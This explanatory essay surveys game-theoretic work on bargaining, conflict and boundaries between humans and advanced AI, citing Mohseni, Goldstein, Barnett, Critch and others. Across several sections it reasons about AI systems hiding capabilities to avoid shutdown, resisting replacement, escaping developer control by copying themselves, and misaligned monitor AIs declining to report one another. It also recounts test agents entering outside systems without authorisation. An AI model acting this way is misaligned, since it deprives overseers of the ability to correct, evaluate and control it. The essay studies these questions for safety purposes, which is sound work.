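The term 1 − θ measures what the AI needs from humans, and γ measures the damage humans can do. Together they must exceed a quarter before the AI will accept a line that leaves humans no worse off than they were before AI.

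| Output the AI could manage alone | Damage humans could do | Most the AI would leave humans |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 80% | 0% | 20% |
| 80% | 10% | 30% |
| 95% | 10% | 15% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% |

In the third row, the AI would accept a quarter for humans. That would leave it with 75 percent of its full output, compared with 80 percent in a world without humans. Like the shopkeeper who pays for peace, it would give up the difference to avoid attack, and it would gain if it found another way to protect itself. Mohseni does not count this as mutualism, the biologists' word for a relationship that benefits both partners.

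A more capable AI is not automatically worse for humans, because the AI's capability does not appear in the condition. But greater capability can shrink the damage term. If humans could destroy equipment that produces 10 units, they could threaten a tenth of the output of an AI that produces 100 units, but only a hundredth of the output of one that produces 1,000.

Even if the AI would accept humans getting a quarter, bargaining may not give them that share. Suppose the AI could produce half of its output alone, humans can't damage it, and conflict would cost humans half of what they had before AI. Humans would then accept any share above about 9.5 percent, and the AI would accept any human share below 50 percent. Any line between 9.5 and 25 percent would leave humans worse off than before AI, though both sides would prefer it to conflict. An AI that could dictate terms would leave humans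 little more than 9.5 percent.

An equal split was the obvious line for the herders on the plain strip, but it would give this AI only what it could produce alone, so the AI would have no reason to agree. The standard of living that humans had before AI might be a better focal point. Both sides could find it in the historical record, and it falls inside the range. But a powerful AI would have good reason to propose another line, and other dates in history would suggest other standards.

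### Labour, chips and power

An AI's dependence on humans in general does not protect any particular human. If an AI can buy the same labour from several groups, the groups will undercut one another until each gets only its fallback. Mohseni concludes that only those who control something the AI can't get elsewhere have leverage. Chips and the power to run them may qualify, at least until machines can make and maintain both without people.

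In one of his computed examples, the 5 percent of the population who control what the AI depends on stay above their baseline without any alignment until the AI is 92 percent independent. The rest of the population already need an alignment (α) of 0.81 to stay above theirs when the AI is 50 percent independent. Much of this gap comes from his assumption that the rest have less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. If they matched the small group in both respects, they would need no alignment at 50 percent. A line that both the AI and the owners of the chips respected could therefore still leave most people below their baseline.

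Competition among AI systems would help humans, but only up to a limit. If several systems want the same human partners, they will bid up the human share until it reaches 1 − θ, where the winner gains nothing from winning. Two systems that could each produce 95 percent of their output alone would not offer humans more than 5 percent.

### An AI that needs nothing from humans

If an AI is fully independent, can't be damaged by humans and doesn't care about them, it loses something on every unit it leaves them. Whether it leaves them a quarter then depends on its alignment.

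When humans already have a quarter of the resources in the example, a small extra amount is worth 4/e, or about 1.47, to them for each unit. The AI could use the same resources to produce κ units of whatever it aims at, where κ is its capability. If it can dictate terms, it leaves humans a full quarter only if α × 1.47 is at least (1 − α) × κ. The alignment required is therefore

α = κ ÷ (κ + 1.47).

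The required alignment is about 0.40 for a capability of 1, 0.87 for a capability of 10, and 0.985 for a capability of 100. The exact numbers matter little because they depend on the units used to measure the two payoffs. For any fixed units, though, the required alignment approaches 1 as capability grows.

This result assumes that the AI's goals are insatiable, so that as its capability grows, extra resources become ever more valuable to it relative to their value to humans. Mohseni tested how much depends on this assumption by solving the model for 16,384 combinations of parameter values. When the value of resources to the AI grew with its capability, 42 percent of the combinations required an α of at least 0.9, compared with none when it did not grow. These percentages reflect the ranges he chose and are not probabilities, but they show that the need for near-perfect alignment comes from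 the assumption about goals.

He also assumes that as AI improves, it becomes more independent, gains bargaining power, and can do humans more harm, while the harm humans can do to it shrinks relative to its output. These assumptions all seem plausible, but any could fail. For example, new kinds of work that only people can do might keep appearing. The model also treats each side as a single bargainer for most purposes.

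An AI that needs nothing from humans could still leave them much worse off without attacking them. Mohseni accepts that if the AI can get what it wants without touching anything humans have, then δ is 0 and humans keep what they had before AI. But an AI that can outbid people for land, energy and materials reduces what they have left if bargaining fails. The economics writer Noah Smith expects well-paid work to remain for most people, but he makes an exception for this case because, if computing can be made from energy, it might be profitable to starve people to run more AI.

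Growth might also greatly reduce the share of resources that humans need. If AI made resources a hundred times as productive in human hands, humans would need only 1 percent of them to be as well off as before. An AI that needed humans for 2 percent of its output could then leave them that 1 percent and still be better off than without them. But people need land and food, and technology can reduce the amounts only so far.

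Alignment would also have to survive competition among AI systems. Suppose aligned systems leave humans 25 percent of the resources, misaligned ones leave nothing, and systems multiply in proportion to what they keep. If monitors catch a misaligned system half the time and take away 40 percent of its resources, it loses 20 percent on average, less than the 25 percent that aligned systems give up, so misaligned systems spread. To prevent this, the average penalty has to be at least 25 percent.

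The penalty weakens if the monitors are AI systems drawn from the same population. Suppose monitors impose an average penalty of 40 percent when all of them are aligned, and misaligned monitors never report anyone. Misaligned systems then die out if they start below 37.5 percent of the population and take over if they start above it. A line between humans and AI could therefore survive a few defectors but collapse if a shock pushed the misaligned share past that threshold.

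### Why the two sides might fight

Mohseni asks whether a peaceful bargain is better for humans than life before AI. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2026) asks whether the two sides would reach such a bargain at all. The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's account of war and thinks the usual causes of war would be especially strong between humans and AI.

Humans and AI systems might disagree about who would win a war. AI capabilities are hard to measure, such a war would have no precedent, and the two sides may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Two herders who each believed they had a 65 percent chance of winning had no line they could both accept, and humans and AI systems could easily be in the same position.

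Mohseni adds a reason why measurement may not solve this. Suppose humans would shut down a highly capable system if they knew how capable it was. If the system gains 10 from being allowed to continue and loses 1 by hiding its abilities, it does better to hide them unless evaluators catch more than 90 percent of such attempts. An aligned system would have the same reason to hide, so humans could not tell from concealment which systems are dangerous. The argument holds only if highly capable systems are rare enough that humans still trust a low score.

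AI capabilities may also rise quickly and in jumps, which creates the commitment problem that made the eastern herder consider fighting early. Goldstein suggests limiting the growth of capabilities for this reason. Slower growth would also give each side time to see whether the other kept to its terms.

The other cause of war he gives is a shortage of focal points. Human armies have sometimes agreed to limits such as sparing cities, treating prisoners decently or keeping a war within a region. Such limits are easier to find when both sides have cities, territory and soldiers who might be captured. AI systems may have none of these, so if humans asked an AI to spare their cities, it might have nothing similar for them to spare in return.

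Goldstein proposes making the two sides more alike, perhaps by giving AI systems physical territory. A fenced data centre would at least give both sides a visible line. It could also give the AI something to lose by fighting, which the landless herder did not have.

But territory can strengthen its owner, as the ridge in the herders' strip did. Suppose a data centre with its own power station raised the AI's independence from 70 to 80 percent. The most the AI would leave humans would fall from 30 percent of the resources to 20, which is below the quarter they need. If humans could credibly threaten to destroy equipment there worth a tenth of the AI's output, the AI would again leave them up to 30 percent. Humans therefore best preserve their position if they can still attack the AI's territory, which gives the AI good reason to fortify it.

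Limits that don't require the two sides to be alike may be easier to find. A ban on running any copy of an AI outside its owner's machines differs in kind from permission to run a few copies elsewhere, much as "no gas" differed from "some gas", and both sides could recognise the difference. Humans would still need a way to detect hidden copies, because secret violations are more likely when nobody can verify compliance.

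Goldstein limits his analysis to AI systems with roughly human-level power. He thinks strategic models of conflict don't apply when one side is much stronger, as with people and the ants whose hills they step on.

### The right to sign a contract

For systems in that middle range, the law might change what each side gains by fighting. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from current law, under which an AI system is the property of the company that made it. If a company finds that its system shares only 40 percent of the company's goals, it would gain by replacing the system with one that shares 80 percent. A system that cares about its own goals has reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein argue that each side would then do best to disable the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

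Punishing AI systems for bad behaviour would add little under these conditions, because a system that already expects to be shut down has little left to lose. Salib and Goldstein reject a legal right not to be shut down as a solution, because humans could not credibly promise to respect it as AI improved. Such a right is also roughly zero-sum, since the AI would benefit from it at humans' expense.

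One proposal would give AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, all of which corporations already have. An AI might promise a cure for a cancer in exchange for computing power, which it could use for its own goals. Courts could enforce a bargain of this size, but not a contract in which humans and AI promised never to destroy each other, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach.

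If the two sides have enough small contracts ahead of them, they may not need a large promise. Suppose humans and an AI each face the payoffs below, and trade would be worth 5 a year to each side for ten years.

| | Humans stay peaceful | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI stays peaceful, without trade | 40 | 0 |
| AI stays peaceful, with trade | 90 | 0 |
| AI attacks | 60 | 20 |

Without trade, the AI does better by attacking, whatever humans do. With trade, it does better by staying peaceful if humans do, because peace gives it 90 and attacking gives it 60. If humans attack, it still does better by attacking. Contracts turn the situation into Myerson's friendly-or-aggressive game, with one peaceful equilibrium and one violent one. The AI should stay peaceful if it thinks humans are more than 40 percent likely to do so. Trade worth 10 a year would lower this threshold to 20 percent.

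Rights of this kind would therefore make peace possible but not ensure it, since both sides would still have to come to expect the peaceful equilibrium. Visible respect for property might help. If people and AI systems see courts enforce the systems' contracts against companies, and see the systems keep their side of those contracts, each group has some evidence about what the other will do next.

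The arrangement also requires humans to have something worth trading for. If the gain from trade fell to 1 a year, peace would be worth only 50 to the AI, and it would again do better to attack. Salib and Goldstein expect human work to keep some value even if AI becomes better at everything, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can produce 100 designs or 10 repairs in an hour, while a person can produce one of either. The AI gives up 10 designs for each repair it makes, while the person gives up only one. If the AI gives the person three designs in exchange for a repair, both gain.

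Mohseni accepts that comparative advantage would give humans some value to the AI, but points out that this value has to exceed the share they need. The person who earns three designs for each repair may still be unable to afford food if AI systems are bidding for the same land, and also has to compete with everyone else who can do repairs. Salib and Goldstein themselves set aside the most capable systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans".

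A court could protect humans after that point only if something made the AI obey it. If the enforcer were another AI, human safety would depend on that AI's values. If the constraint were built into the AI itself, it would be a form of alignment. Law can keep a line in place only while both sides have some other reason to fear the consequences of breaking it.

### Freedom, payment and exit

Some proposals would change an AI's fallback more directly. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) expects that some AI agents will soon have their own goals and seek autonomy, perhaps by copying themselves out of their developer's systems. The "AI control" approach, which Barnett associates with the researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, would keep such agents from escaping. Barnett would consider giving them legal freedom instead. They would then have less reason to deceive people,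 since they could pursue their goals openly and legally.

Barnett is considering early agents that could not take over the world by force. This makes the offer safer, because freedom under the law is probably the best that such agents can get. But it leaves open what happens when they or their successors grow stronger. The masters who dismissed their overseers as part of the bargain lost their only means of enforcing it. Humans who free AI systems would still have police, courts and valuable trade, but these would have to remain effective as the systems grew stronger.

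Barnett has also argued that an AI with limited goals would have little reason to harm humans it no longer needs, because satisfying them would take few resources. Mohseni agrees that this holds if humans care only about what they consume. If they also want to be able to correct the AI, it has to give up more to satisfy them, because a correction might prevent it from reaching its goal. In his model, the better human oversight works, the more the AI must care about humans to tolerate it.

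A more modest proposal, made in 2025 by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, is for developers to offer deals to early AI systems that have hidden goals. A system might reveal that it is misaligned, or do useful safety work, in return for resources later. Suppose a system gives itself a 5 percent chance of escaping with gains worth 100, so that staying hidden is worth 5. If developers offer resources worth 10, the system should accept if it is more than 50 percent sure that they will deliver, because the deal is then worth more than 5.

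The developers have to offer more as the system's chance of escape rises. At a 30 percent chance, staying hidden is worth 30, so at the same level of trust they would have to offer more than 50. They therefore do better to make such offers early and build a record of keeping them, even with systems too weak to punish a broken promise. Mohseni similarly argues that humans should set up ways for AI to commit itself while they can still halt its development. Terms set later would reflect the AI's greater strength.

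Developers can also let a system decline or leave. In August 2025 Anthropic gave two of its Claude models the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users. This is a small step, since the user can start another conversation at once and the model still has nowhere else to go. The model also remains in the bargain with its developer, so this ability is not an outside option in Binmore and his colleagues' sense.

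To have a real option to leave, an AI system would need resources to keep running, such as computing power that its developer could not reclaim. Under the outside-option principle, this option would improve the system's terms only if leaving was worth more to it than staying. It might still make sabotage less attractive, because a system that objected to its work could leave instead of pretending to cooperate. However, humans would no longer control any system that left.

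The ability to leave can also protect boundaries by punishing those who violate them. *Respect for Boundaries as Non-Arbitrary Coordination Norms* gives the example of a poker player who pretends to match a bet to learn how others react. If the rest of the table tolerates this, honest players can move to another table, leaving the cheats to play with each other. The argument works well where there are many alternatives. AI systems that could choose among developers might avoid those who break their promises, but humans who share one planet with a very powerful AI could not easily leave.

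### Boundaries inside the machine

Critch's bargaining argument relied on walls and customs that give each side a fallback. In 2022 and 2023 he also applied the idea to AI design. He reasoned that a boundary is often easier to identify than a preference. An observer can, in principle, measure how much information passes between an AI and its surroundings, whereas people's preferences have to be inferred from what they do. If so, developers might teach an AI to respect boundaries before they know how to teach it everything people want.

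He compares a well-behaved AI to an electrician. A customer who lets an electrician in to fix the wiring hasn't given them permission to come back and unplug the living room heater, even if that would prevent electrical faults, or to send messages from the customer's email account. The job determines which boundaries the electrician may cross and for what purpose. An AI of this kind would likewise pursue a goal only by permitted means.

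The AI researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, has the related aim of using boundaries to write formal rules against harming people, overriding their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation. He does not claim that this would cover everything safety requires. People also need clean air and water, for example, which are not part of anyone's body or home.

A rule against crossing boundaries also needs to allow for consent. Dalrymple's example is a patient who lets a surgeon cut out a tumour. An AI that protected every person's skin without exception would stop the operation. Minor intrusions are harder to classify, because almost everything people do affects someone else a little, even breathing in a shared room. Two AI systems with slightly different definitions could disagree about whether one of them had crossed a boundary, as Myerson's neighbours could disagree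 about their frontier.

In the conjecture, the herders stop at a stream because each expects resistance beyond it. An AI successfully trained to respect human boundaries would stop even if nobody could resist. This would be much safer for humans, but the boundary would hold because of alignment rather than bargaining. Technical boundaries do not yet hold reliably, since AI agents under test in 2026 entered outside systems without authorisation.

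### What strangers would agree on

Critch (2026), in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, suggests another reason why an AI might respect boundaries. Critch imagines members of many very different civilisations who can't communicate and know almost nothing about each other. Each must say whether stealing is good or bad, and each tries to give the most common answer. Stealing here means taking resources across a boundary without permission, in a way that upsets expectations about who controls what.

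Critch argues that the participants would answer that stealing is "bad". Any civilisation has parts that need to rely on some resources to plan, and constant theft would force each part to devote a lot to guarding them. This argument is short and general, while an argument that stealing is good needs special circumstances. Each participant can notice this difference and expect the others to notice it, which makes "bad" the focal answer. Critch thinks the same reasoning supports stable, recognisable resource boundaries between humans and AI, and a preference for bargaining for resources rather than seizing them.

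Critch's argument is about what the participants would say, which he distinguishes from what they would do. He recalls communities where everyone knew that the expected answer to a question about sex before marriage was "bad", and most people had it anyway. An AI could likewise know where humans expect it to stop and keep going. Schelling's river stops an army because crossing it changes what the enemy does next, but an AI that knows the right answer about stealing has a reason to stop only if it shares that view or wants to cooperate with others who care about it.

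In a comment on the essay, the writer Wei Dai doubted that the answer would be so general. When he programs with AI agents, he often terminates one that has gone wrong and takes back the resources he gave it. He imagined a civilisation made up entirely of such agents, serving one central superintelligence that had taken over its planet by conquest or threats. Such a civilisation might regard asking permission as a waste of resources, or might never think of stealing as a moral issue.

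One could reply that Wei Dai isn't stealing in Critch's sense, because nobody expects a coding agent to keep its resources. But this makes the norm less reassuring. If taking resources counts as stealing only when it upsets settled expectations, a powerful AI could avoid the charge by never letting humans form such expectations. Similarly, the herder whose neighbour raided him every autumn had come to expect the raids, so they no longer upset his expectations.

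Another reader thought that stealing from outsiders should be a separate question from stealing within a group, and that some civilisations would call stealing from outsiders good. Critch answered that groups also belong to something larger, which does better if they don't rob each other. This is convincing where the groups need each other or may meet someone stronger. A civilisation that expects neither to need others nor to meet someone stronger has less to gain from such restraint.

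The same difficulty arises between humans and a much stronger AI. Parties of roughly similar power have obvious reasons to respect each other's boundaries, because each can help or hurt the other. People do not respect grass in the same way. Critch accepts that the norm protects grass far less than it protects humans, but insists that a small value is different from no value.

Whether an AI that cared only slightly about humans would leave them enough depends on what else it could do with the resources. In Mohseni's model, an AI that needed nothing from humans and gave their payoff a weight of only 1 percent would leave them the quarter they need if an extra unit of resources was worth about a hundred times as much to humans as to the AI. That could be true of an AI whose goals were nearly satisfied, but not of one that could always use more.
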